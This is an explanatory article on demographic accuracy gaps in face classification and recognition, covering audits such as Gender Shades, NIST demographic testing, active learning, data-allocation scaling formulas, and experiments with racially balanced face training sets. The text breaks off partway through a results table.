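# Active learning and accuracy gaps between demographic groups in face datasets

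## What are demographic slices and accuracy gaps, and how does active learning work?

A face classifier predicts something about a person from a photograph of their face, such as their gender, their age or whether they are smiling. Engineers train it on many photographs paired with the right answers, called labels, and adjust the model until its predictions match them. A related technology, face recognition, decides whether two photographs show the same person. Both kinds of system often make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, and their error rates tend to be highest for people who appear rarely in the training photographs. Photographs are plentiful, but labels usually cost money because a person has to look at each image. Active learning is a way to spend a limited labelling budget by having a partly trained model help choose which photographs people label next. Researchers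 have proposed it as a cheap way to find more examples of under-represented people and so bring the error rates closer together.

### Slices, groups and gaps

A slice is a subset of the data defined by one or more attributes, such as women over 60 with dark skin, or photographs taken at night. A group is a slice defined by demographic attributes such as gender, age, ancestry or skin tone. A group label records which group a photograph belongs to, and is separate from the label the model must predict. For example, a smile detector predicts "smiling" or "not smiling", while a note that the person is a 70-year-old woman is a group label. Many datasets lack group labels, and the detector may never receive them.

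Suppose that a developer tests a smile detector on 10,000 photographs, of which 500 show members of a smaller group. The numbers are invented.

| | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 9,500 | 9,125 | 96.1% |
| Smaller group | 500 | 375 | 75.0% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

The overall figure hides the failure because it is a weighted average. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for groups that do not overlap and together cover the population. Overall error is the sum of each group's error multiplied by its share of the population. Here that is 0.95 × 3.95% + 0.05 × 25%, or 5%. Even if the detector got every photograph of the smaller group wrong, its overall accuracy would still be above 91%.

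The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the groups, here 21.1 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 75%. A developer could close the gap without changing worst-group accuracy by making the detector worse for the larger group. Both measures are less certain than overall accuracy because they rest on fewer photographs. With 500 test images, sampling error alone leaves the 75% uncertain by about four points either way, and with 50 images by about twelve.

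Demographic parity holds when each group receives positive predictions at the same rate, and people easily confuse it with equal accuracy. A detector that calls half of each group "smiling" satisfies demographic parity even if most of the people it picks in one group aren't smiling. A perfect detector violates it if 60% of one group and 40% of another are smiling.

The allocation is the share of the training set that comes from each group, which may differ greatly from the group's share of the population. Rolf and colleagues treat allocation as something a developer can choose, but concede that counting examples from each group is an "imperfect proxy" for representation.

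### The Gender Shades audits

Gaps like the one in the table became widely known through an audit of commercial products. In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In two existing test sets of faces, they found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. So they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports the results for each combination of gender and skin type. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product assigned to the wrong gender.

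| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Looking at gender alone or skin type alone would have understated the disparity. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

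One possible explanation was poorer photographs from the African parliaments. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistently lit and included many people of both lighter and darker skin. The pattern held, and every one of Microsoft's mistakes there was on a darker-skinned woman. They could not check the training data because none of the companies described it. Inferring from the errors, they suggested that the products had been trained on too few faces of darker-skinned women.

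In 2019 Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up to the first audit. As Rolf and colleagues describe it, the companies had responded by collecting more data on the groups that the first audit had shown to be badly served, which often raised overall accuracy as well. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size, so when one group supplies most of the errors, reducing that group's errors can noticeably raise the average. The follow-up is encouraging evidence for targeted data collection, but it compares finished products from the outside, so it cannot separate the effect of the new photographs from the effect of other changes the companies made.

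### The size of the gaps now

The fullest current measurements concern face recognition, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms submitted by developers around the world. Such an algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody, so if an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, the first group has more false matches.

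False match rates can differ widely between demographic groups. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) showed that one 2023 algorithm, at a single threshold, wrongly matched pairs of Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons and pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000. The difference in accuracy is only 1.4 percentage points, but NIST pays attention to the ratio, which is over 200, because many systems search a whole database. If the false match rate is *f* and the database holds *N* people, a search for someone who is not in it has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* chance of producing a false alarm. If the database holds 500 people from the same group as the person being searched for, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% at the Polish rate, and a false alarm is almost certain at the Nigerian rate. Some search algorithms do not follow this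 formula, and their false alarm rates stay roughly level as the database grows.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) covers database searches. NIST searched with 858,098 visa-style photographs against 727,975 border-crossing photographs and grouped people by sex and region of birth, using country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. In its examples, the false alarm rate reached about 200 times the rate for East European women among East Asian women and about 19 times among West African women, though one algorithm stayed within three times.

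These ratios depend partly on how many people from each group are in the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A group with more entries has more chances of a false match, so NIST also divides each group's false alarm rate by its number of entries. This correction shrinks the East Asian ratio but enlarges the West African one. In the corrected examples, West African women had false match rates about 4 to 60 times those of East European women, depending on the algorithm.

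False matches can cause serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026.

Better training data might close only some of these gaps. NIST says false matches vary between groups because developers have not trained their algorithms on diverse data or trained them to equalise false match rates. Grother's observation that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces fits the first cause. Misses vary much less between groups and have more to do with photography. NIST's summary page, *FRTE Demographics*, gives the examples of underexposed dark skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. Extra training photographs cannot restore detail that the camera did not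 capture.

There is also some sign of progress. According to NIST, some developers have addressed the differences in recognition since 2019. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a May 2026 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that demographic disparities in age estimation from faces were falling among the newest algorithms NIST had tested. Age estimation is a form of attribute prediction, the kind of task that Gender Shades examined.

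### The active learning loop

If a model makes some of its errors on a group because it was trained on too few photographs of that group, a developer needs to find and label more of them without labelling everything. Suppose the developer has 100,000 unlabelled photographs, called the pool, and money for 10,000 labels, called the budget. Active learning then works as follows.

1. The developer draws a random seed set from the pool, say 1,000 photographs, and pays people to label them.
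2. The developer trains a first model on the seed set.
3. The model processes every photograph still in the pool, and an acquisition function turns its output into a score for how useful a label would be.
4. People label a batch of high-scoring photographs, say another 1,000, which then join the training set.
5. The developer retrains the model on the enlarged set and returns to step 3.

After nine such rounds, the budget is spent. Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *BoSS*, write the total budget as *B* = *b* + *A* · *b*, where *b* is the size of the seed set and of each batch, and *A* is the number of rounds. Developers label in batches because one new example barely changes a large neural network and retraining can take hours or days. Ideally, they would try every possible batch and keep the one that improved the model most. They score images instead because a pool of only 1,000 images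 contains about 2.6 × 10²³ different batches of ten, and testing them would require labels that nobody has yet.

Acquisition functions fall into three broad families.

- **Uncertainty.** These functions pick the photographs on which the current model is least sure, for instance those where it gives "smiling" 52% and "not smiling" 48%. They rest on the assumption that difficult examples teach the model most.
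- **Diversity.** These functions pick photographs that together cover the pool, commonly by sorting the images into clusters and drawing from each. They avoid spending a batch on near-copies of one picture, and they can work even when the model's own predictions are still poor.
- **Similarity to a target.** These functions start from a few examples of the slice that the developer wants and pick the pool photographs that most resemble them. Resemblance here means closeness between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents images.

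Many methods combine families. Huseljic and colleagues, who studied image classification in general, note that no single strategy has performed best across all kinds of data, models and budgets. Some strategies do well in the early rounds and fail later. Huseljic and colleagues also define the goal of active learning as the lowest average error over all examples, and for accuracy gaps this matters more than the choice of family. A group that is 5% of the population has 5% of the weight in that average. The standard goal doesn't require the loop to look for that group, so if active learning narrows a gap, it does so as a by-product or because someone has changed the goal.

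Uncertainty sampling might narrow accuracy gaps as a by-product, because a model ought to be unsure about people it has rarely seen. Doubt that more labelled examples would remove is called model uncertainty. Irreducible noise is the doubt that remains however much data the developer adds, as with a badly blurred photograph. If rare faces produce a lot of model uncertainty, uncertainty sampling should select them from the pool without any group labels, and formulas such as BALD try to isolate this kind of uncertainty. Gender Shades offers a little support. Of the three products it tested, only IBM's returned a confidence score with each answer, and the scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. The scores were lower for the group with more errors, but not low enough. Read as probabilities, they would mean an error rate of at most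 25% for darker-skinned women, while the actual rate was 34.7%.

That shortfall is also the reason for worry, because the model that scores the pool was trained on the same lopsided data that produced the gap. In the example above, a group that is 5% of the pool contributes about 50 photographs to the seed set. A model trained on so few of these faces may be confidently wrong about the next one, and uncertainty sampling would then skip it. Each batch tilts the training set further towards whatever the acquisition function favours, and the next model is trained on that set.

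## How much does extra data from a group improve accuracy for that group?

Labelling more photographs of a rare group narrows an accuracy gap only if it lowers the model's error on that group, and the size of that reduction varies widely. In some experiments, a group's error rises steeply once the group falls below a tenth of the training set, while in others, removing the group entirely made little difference. Most of these experiments used everyday images, medical scans, text or tables rather than faces.

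### Three sources of a group's error

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula that predicts a group's error from the make-up of the training set:

error on group *g* ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total across all groups. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ from group to group. The exponents p and q set how quickly error falls as n_g and n grow.

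The own-group term, σ² × n_g^(−p), shrinks only when the developer adds examples from that group. It represents what the model has to learn about the group separately, such as how a smile looks on a deeply lined face. The shared term, τ² × n^(−q), shrinks with every new example from any group, because much of what makes a smile is the same on everybody. The floor, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer adds. It includes irreducible noise and the errors of a model too simple for the task.

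For a minority group, the own-group term is often the larger one because n_g is small. If 500 of 10,000 training photographs show the minority and both exponents are 0.5, adding 500 more photographs of the minority cuts its own-group term by 29% and its shared term by 2.4%. Adding 500 photographs of the majority instead also cuts the shared term by 2.4% but doesn't change the minority's own-group term. Returns also diminish, since halving the own-group term takes four times as many examples from the group with an exponent of 0.5 and 32 times as many with an exponent of 0.2.

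Two extreme cases show what the constants mean. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data cannot help and τ is zero. If group membership has no bearing on the task and the model handles this correctly, σ is zero, and a photograph of anyone is as useful as one of a minority member. Most disagreement over the value of balanced data is about how close a given problem is to the second case.

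The formula's own-group term grows without bound as n_g approaches zero, so Rolf and colleagues apply the formula only above a minimum number of examples, which they set between 50 and 2,500 depending on the dataset. The formula therefore cannot predict accuracy for a group with no training examples.

### The best share for the average

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of training examples, n, and wants the lowest average error across the population. The shared terms and the floors do not depend on how those examples are divided among the groups, so the developer only needs to minimize the sum, over the groups, of prevalence × σ² × share^(−p), where prevalence is the group's share of the population. This sum is smallest when one more example from any group would reduce it by the same amount. This condition gives Rolf and colleagues' result that each group's best share of the training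 data is proportional to (prevalence × σ²)^(1/(p+1)).

If a minority makes up 10% of the population and σ is equal in both groups, the minority's best share of the training set is 25% when p = 1, because the shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9, which are 0.316 and 0.949. When p = 0.5, its best share is about 19%. As p decreases, the best share gets closer to the group's prevalence.

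The next table works out the own-group terms for p = 1, in units of σ²/n.

| Minority's share of training set | Minority's term | Majority's term | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the minority's share of the data from 10% to 25% cuts its error term by more than half and raises the majority's by a fifth, and the average improves. An equal split does no worse on average than a proportional one. Over-sampling a minority can therefore improve average accuracy as well as the minority's own, even though the group has little weight in the average, because its early examples reduce error far more than the majority's later ones.

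This argument depends on σ. If the model learns the minority much more easily than the majority, the best share can fall below the minority's prevalence. In the example with p = 1, this happens when the minority's σ² is less than a ninth of the majority's. The simple formula also requires the same exponent for every group, but Rolf and colleagues had to let the exponents differ when they fitted the model to real data. Because the formula minimises average error, a developer who cares most about worst-group accuracy would often choose a larger minority share than the formula gives.

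### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, none of them face datasets. They split the examples in each dataset into two groups, kept the size of the training set fixed, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and repeated the training ten times.

| Data | Groups | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images (CIFAR-4) | Animals, vehicles | Does it travel by air or land? |
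| Skin lesion images (ISIC) | Patients 55 and over, patients under 55 | Is the lesion malignant? |
| Book reviews (Goodreads) | History, fantasy | What rating did the reviewer give? |
| Online course records | Students with and without education beyond secondary school | Did the student earn a certificate? |
| US census records (Adult) | Women, men | Is income above $50,000? |

On the everyday images, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than about 10% of the 10,000 training images (about 1,000 images), even though animals had only a 10% weight in that average. On the skin lesions, it rose sharply when older patients made up less than about 20% of the 4,092 training images (about 820 images). A much larger training set might include the same number of images from a group at a much smaller percentage.

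Average error was nearly flat across the middle of the range, while the two groups' errors changed considerably. A developer can therefore often choose the mix with the smaller accuracy gap without raising average error much.

The fitted constants differed between the kinds of data. On the everyday images, the shared term was close to zero, so a group's error depended almost entirely on its own examples. On the skin lesions, images of younger patients seemed to do little for older ones. The own-group exponent for older patients was 0.20, so halving their own-group term takes 32 times the data. On the text and tables, the shared term mattered more. If faces behaved like the text and tables, collecting images of rare faces would be a poor use of effort. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values, because quite different constants fit the same results.

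Extra examples with a different balance of labels can hurt a group's performance, although the formula assumes that an extra example either helps or does nothing. In one set of skin lesion images, a study called SONIC supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its lesions were benign. Leaving SONIC out improved performance on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, measured as the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

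### Planning a collection from a pilot

If the constants were known, a developer could calculate how many examples to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues tried to estimate the constants from a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of the two genres. They trained models on many smaller subsets of the sample, fitted the formula, and used it to choose the mix for a larger collection that would make the higher of the two genres' errors as low as possible. Then they drew new training sets with the recommended mix and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

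On average, the method gave a lower worst-group error than either an equal split or the genres' natural proportions, without raising average error. But its recommendations varied greatly between pilots. The table compares the recommended share for one genre with the share that worked best when the researchers tried every whole percentage.

| Size of new collection | Recommended share, lowest to highest of ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
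|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0002 to 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 to 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 40,000 | 0.00002 to 0.82 | 0.07 |

For a collection of 40,000 reviews, a developer relying on one pilot would have gathered about one review from the genre, and a developer relying on another would have gathered 32,800. The best number was about 2,800. The recommendations varied this much because several curves fit the pilot results about equally well but diverge as the planned collection grows beyond the range of the data. The recommendations were far steadier when the new collection was no larger than the pilot.

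It is therefore safer for a developer to collect data in stages than to spend the whole budget on one forecast. Each stage should be about as large as the data already collected, and the developer should refit the curves before the next purchase. Slice Tuner, a tool for deciding which slices to buy data for, works this way. A minimum share for every group protects against forecasts as extreme as one review in 40,000. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of curve to medical images and online comments and found it unstable too. They used straight lines instead, and they caution against precise targets such as 35% women and 65% men.

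A group's share of the training data may also not need to be exact. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a mathematical model with four groups, one for each combination of two labels and a two-valued attribute such as gender. They calculated accuracy for 117,649 training mixes, giving each group equal weight. The balanced mix scored 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes scored at least 91.8%. In their tests on bird photographs, many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one. They also found that moving a lopsided training set straight towards balance is often not the quickest way to improve it. Their method chooses how to change the mix based on how easily the model's features separate the labels and the attributes, so it avoids the many training runs that a pilot needs. The theory assumes bell-shaped data and a simple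 linear classifier, so it is a rough guide for a deep network trained on photographs.

### Reweighting and subsampling as substitutes

Developers also try to make better use of the examples they already have. Reweighting makes each example from a rare group count for more during training. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size.

Rolf and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods of the first kind. Importance weighting multiplies a group's errors by the ratio of its population share to its training share, so errors for a group with 10% of the population and 1% of the training set count ten times as much. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the model to reduce the error of the group currently doing worst. On the two image datasets, group DRO lowered the groups' errors more than importance weighting did.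 Both methods helped most when one group had a very small share of the training set, and their advantage shrank as the mix approached the best one. Importance weighting made little difference on the course and census records and raised the error on the book reviews.

The formula suggests why weighting a group's examples more heavily is a weak substitute for collecting more. Counting 100 photographs ten times gives a group the influence of 1,000 photographs, but n_g is still 100, and any quirk of those photographs also counts ten times. Rolf and colleagues proved the related result that a different mix of examples, with weights adjusted to match, estimates the same target with less random variation, unless the original weights already suit how variable each group's errors are.

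Subsampling often works, although by this reasoning it should do even worse, since it reduces n and adds nothing to n_g. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to decide whether a person has blond hair. They formed four groups from hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so balancing the groups by subsampling meant keeping 5,548 photographs and discarding about 97% of the set. They ran the same methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, where the smallest group had 56 images.

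| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 |

The differences among the three methods that used group labels were within the noise on both datasets, and subsampling took about a seventh as much computing time as group DRO. Group DRO did clearly better on one of the two text datasets. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that developers should question the habit of simply collecting more data when worst-group accuracy is the goal.

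Subsampling removes a spurious correlation here. In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model can score well by treating "man" as evidence of "not blond". With equal groups, gender no longer predicts hair colour and this shortcut no longer helps. Collecting more photographs in the old proportions would preserve the correlation, which justifies the scepticism of Idrissi and colleagues. However, adding photographs of blond men would weaken it and also provide information that subsampling cannot. The result therefore counts against indiscriminate collection much more than against targeted collection.

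Reweighting can in principle break the same shortcut, but it can fail in large networks. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), Sagawa and colleagues found that in networks with more parameters than training examples, subsampling the majority lowered the minority's error, but giving the minority more weight did not. Such a network can memorise its few minority examples, after which their training loss is close to zero and multiplying it by ten changes almost nothing. In a small simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting did well only if the researchers stopped training early, while subsampling did well however long they trained.

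Stopping training too early can also add to a minority's error. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved in *When majority rules, minority loses* that when the minority's share of the training error is small enough, ordinary training can spend a long time learning almost only the majority's patterns. In one experiment, on images with a 3% minority, they trained a network on the majority alone and then continued on all the data. The network needed 469 further passes through the data on average to settle on a solution that took the minority into account, although its weights had to change by only 0.6%. A developer can cheaply test whether longer training reduces the minority's error before paying for more labels.

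Reweighting a sample cannot add kinds of people it lacks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) splits CelebA so that the blond men in the training set wear no glasses and those in the test set all do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the usual split to 59.8% on this one, and three other established methods scored between 50% and 61%. Glasses may make some photographs harder to classify, so the missing training examples may not explain the whole fall. The paper's own method, which trains the model to tolerate small changes within each group, reached 72.1% on the new split, recovering part of the loss without new data. The remaining loss suggests that a model learns little about a group from a few similar examples.

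Reweighting can also increase errors for one of the groups. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examined a version meant to bring the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together, using six classifiers that predicted whether an event would occur. The rates converged, but the classifiers missed more real cases in the group where the event was more common. The rate of missed cases rose by 2.0 percentage points when that group was the majority and by 6.1 points when it was a 20% minority. A developer who used this kind of reweighting to help a minority could therefore make the model less accurate for that group.

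All these substitutes still need some group labels. Idrissi and colleagues used them to choose among trained models. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, and by about 16 points even with ordinary training.

### When under-representation makes little difference

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a disadvantaged group's training examples widens the gap between groups. They used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. In each, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the group's training examples, left the test data unchanged, and trained ten models per setting. Their main measure was the difference between groups in the share of actual positive cases that the model caught. A positive case meant a good or needed outcome, such as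 a high income or the detection of a disease.

The table shows some of their results in percentage points. In the last column, nobody is missing, but the researchers changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative.

| Data and groups | Full data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
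| Income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing 80% of a group from the training data barely changed the gap on any dataset. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in two of the eight comparisons and narrowed it in one. Wrong labels did more harm. When a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training gave a slightly smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of those differences were within the noise. They concluded that researchers overemphasise under-representation in training data, and they recommend using scarce, well-labelled examples from disadvantaged groups for testing first. They also urge readers not to treat the finding as a reason to neglect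 inclusion.

These results conflict with the scaling formula less than they appear to, because the own-group term is steep only when n_g is small. Judging roughly from the size of the X-ray dataset, more than 2,000 women probably remained in the training set after the researchers removed 80% of them, which may be enough to reach the flat part of the curve. The income data showed a similar pattern, with almost no change until the last women were removed and then a jump.

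The two studies agree on a dataset they both used, the census income records. Rolf and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.018 to women's own-group term, so ten times as many women would lower the term by only 4%. Tables like these have a few columns, such as education and occupation, which may relate to income in much the same way for most people. Extra data from a group matters much more for the everyday images, because knowing what a plane looks like does not help much with recognizing a bird.

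The choice of measure also accounts for some of the difference. Ceccon and colleagues tracked the gap between groups rather than each group's results. On the chest X-rays, the proportion of cases caught dropped slightly for both men and women as women were removed from the training set, so the gap understated the decline.

Alloula and colleagues trained models on a random part of each of four datasets: coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They then continued the training on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the second stage included only older patients or none. The skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the second stage included none from that source. Groups did not reliably benefit more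 from extra data if they had been rare in the first stage, if the model had started out worse on them, or if their labels were unbalanced.

The distance between groups in the model's embeddings was the better predictor of how much extra data from a group improves its accuracy. Alloula and colleagues compared examples with the same label from different groups. If the two groups' embeddings overlap, the model already treats them alike, so examples from one group also teach it about the other, and σ is close to zero. If the embeddings lie far apart, the model has to learn each group from its own examples, and σ is large.

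They backed this with a proof for the case where the developer retrains only the network's last layer. If the distance between the groups' embeddings is at most ε, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate), changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This bound is loose in practice. In the digit experiment, the distance between digits above and below five was 0.17, so the 2ε term alone allows a change of 34 points. The correlation they measured between distance and sensitivity is stronger evidence, and it also appeared when they trained whole networks from scratch.

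They also tried the method on two large models built for radiology. The embeddings separated images by procedure and camera view more than by age, ethnicity or gender. As predicted, balancing the new training data by procedure or view raised the groups' average accuracy by two to three points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect. A developer could make the same measurement on a face network before buying labels, using a sample of photographs whose groups are known. The estimate becomes unreliable for very small groups, and the smallest group in their skin data had 60 images.

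Extra data from a group could well affect that group's accuracy differently for faces than for X-rays. The general-purpose radiology models separated patients by age and gender more than the models trained for a single diagnosis did, probably because they have to encode more about each image. A face recognition network has to encode whatever distinguishes one person from another, so it may well separate groups widely too. Experiments with racially balanced face datasets test this directly.

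## Does a racially balanced training set give equal accuracy on faces?

A face recognition network trained on equal numbers of people from four racial groups is usually still more accurate on White faces than on the others. Balancing the training set seems to remove much of the gap caused by an unbalanced one, but some unequal mixes do better than an equal one. Part of the remaining gap comes from the decision threshold, the quality of the photographs, and features such as hairstyle, which adding people to the training set may do little to fix.

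### Face verification and its usual test

Most of these experiments concern face verification, the form of face recognition that compares two photographs instead of searching a database. Unlike a smile detector, which has the same fixed set of answers for everybody, a verification network has to compare people it has never seen. Developers usually train the network to identify which of several thousand known people each photograph shows. They then discard the part that names people and keep the part that turns a photograph into an embedding, which the system uses to compare new faces.

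The training label is a person's identity. A developer who wants more data from a group can add new people or add more photographs of people already in the set, and these two choices can have different effects.

The usual test is Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), still a standard benchmark in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). It covers four groups, White, Black, East Asian and South Asian (labelled Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian in the dataset). Each group has 6,000 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs show the same person twice, and half show two different people from the same group, so guessing scores 50%. Sampling error alone makes each group's accuracy uncertain by about half a percentage point either way at 95% accuracy, and by about one point at 75%.

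Researchers often train on BUPT-Balancedface, which holds about 1.25 million photographs of 28,000 celebrities, 7,000 from each of the same four groups. The photographs are divided less evenly, with about 326,000 of White people and 275,000 of South Asian people. Both datasets assign every face to one of the four groups, which sometimes differs from how the person identifies.

### What happens when one group is missing

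Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, trained one network on all of BUPT-Balancedface and four more on subsets that each left out one group. The table gives each network's accuracy on RFW, in percent.

| Training set | Black | East Asian | South Asian | White | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 2.8 |
| No Black faces | 80.3 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 14.6 |
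| No East Asian faces | 92.3 | 84.0 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 11.2 |
| No South Asian faces | 92.1 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 5.1 |
| No White faces | 91.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 2.2 |

Leaving a group out of the training set lowered that group's accuracy by 4 to 13 points and every other group's by less than one point. A group's accuracy on faces therefore depends heavily on its own examples, which makes faces more like the everyday images in Rolf and colleagues' experiments than like their census records. The loss was much larger for Black and East Asian faces than for White and South Asian ones, so photographs of other groups make up for missing examples better for some groups than for others.

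The last row shows that judging a training set by its gap can be misleading. The network trained without White faces had the smallest gap of the five, but it was less accurate than the balanced network on every group. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.9% for the balanced network.

Huber and colleagues also tested two published networks trained on CASIA-WebFace, which is about 85% White. Those networks scored about 93% on White faces and 84% to 86% on Black and East Asian ones, a gap of more than eight points. The balanced network's gap was about a third as large. This smaller gap can't be attributed to balance alone, because the training sets also differ in size and the networks differ in design.

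The balanced network's gap of 2.8 points is not specific to one design. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2020) compared several methods trained on the same balanced set, and all of them were most accurate on White faces. Deeper networks had somewhat smaller gaps, with 3.3 points at 34 layers and 2.4 points at 100 layers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three other groups.

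### Training with fewer White faces

Gong and colleagues then asked whether White faces are easier to recognise. They kept 7,000 people from each of the other groups and reduced the number of White people in steps. The figures are again RFW accuracies in percent, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| White people in training set | White | Black | East Asian | South Asian | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
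| 7,000 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 2.0 |
| 3,500 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 1.1 |

White accuracy stayed the highest even when the training set held seven times as many people from each of the other groups. It stopped being the highest only when the training set had no White faces, and even then it matched Black and East Asian accuracy to within sampling error. Huber and colleagues' network did worse on White faces in that case, with accuracy about a point below that of any other group. In both studies, though, removing every White face lowered White accuracy by only four or five points, compared with a drop of nearly 13 points for Black faces in the equivalent test.

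Halving the number of White people in the training set did not lower accuracy on White faces, but removing the last 1,000 lowered it by 2.8 points. This fits the scaling formula, which predicts that accuracy on a group rises steeply with the first examples of that group and then levels off. Accuracy on White faces had leveled off by 3,500 people.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the lead persists either because White faces may be intrinsically easier for these networks to tell apart or because the White pairs in RFW may be easier. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the test photographs never changed. If the test pairs are the cause, part of the measured gap would not exist in a test with equally difficult pairs, and changing the training set could not be expected to remove that part.

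### Unequal mixes that beat the balanced one

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested 89 racial mixes of training data in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Each training set had 18 photographs of each of 5,000 people from BUPT-Balancedface, about a fourteenth of the full set, so accuracies were much lower than in the studies above. The table shows accuracy on RFW, in percent, for six of the mixes.

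| Training mix | Black | East Asian | South Asian | White | Average | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 80.7 | 74.8 | 9.0 |
| 30% Black, 23% each of the others | 73.0 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 7.6 |
| 60% Black, 13% each of the others | 76.0 | 72.1 | 75.8 | 80.7 | 76.1 | 8.7 |
| All Black | 78.9 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 76.0 | 7.9 |
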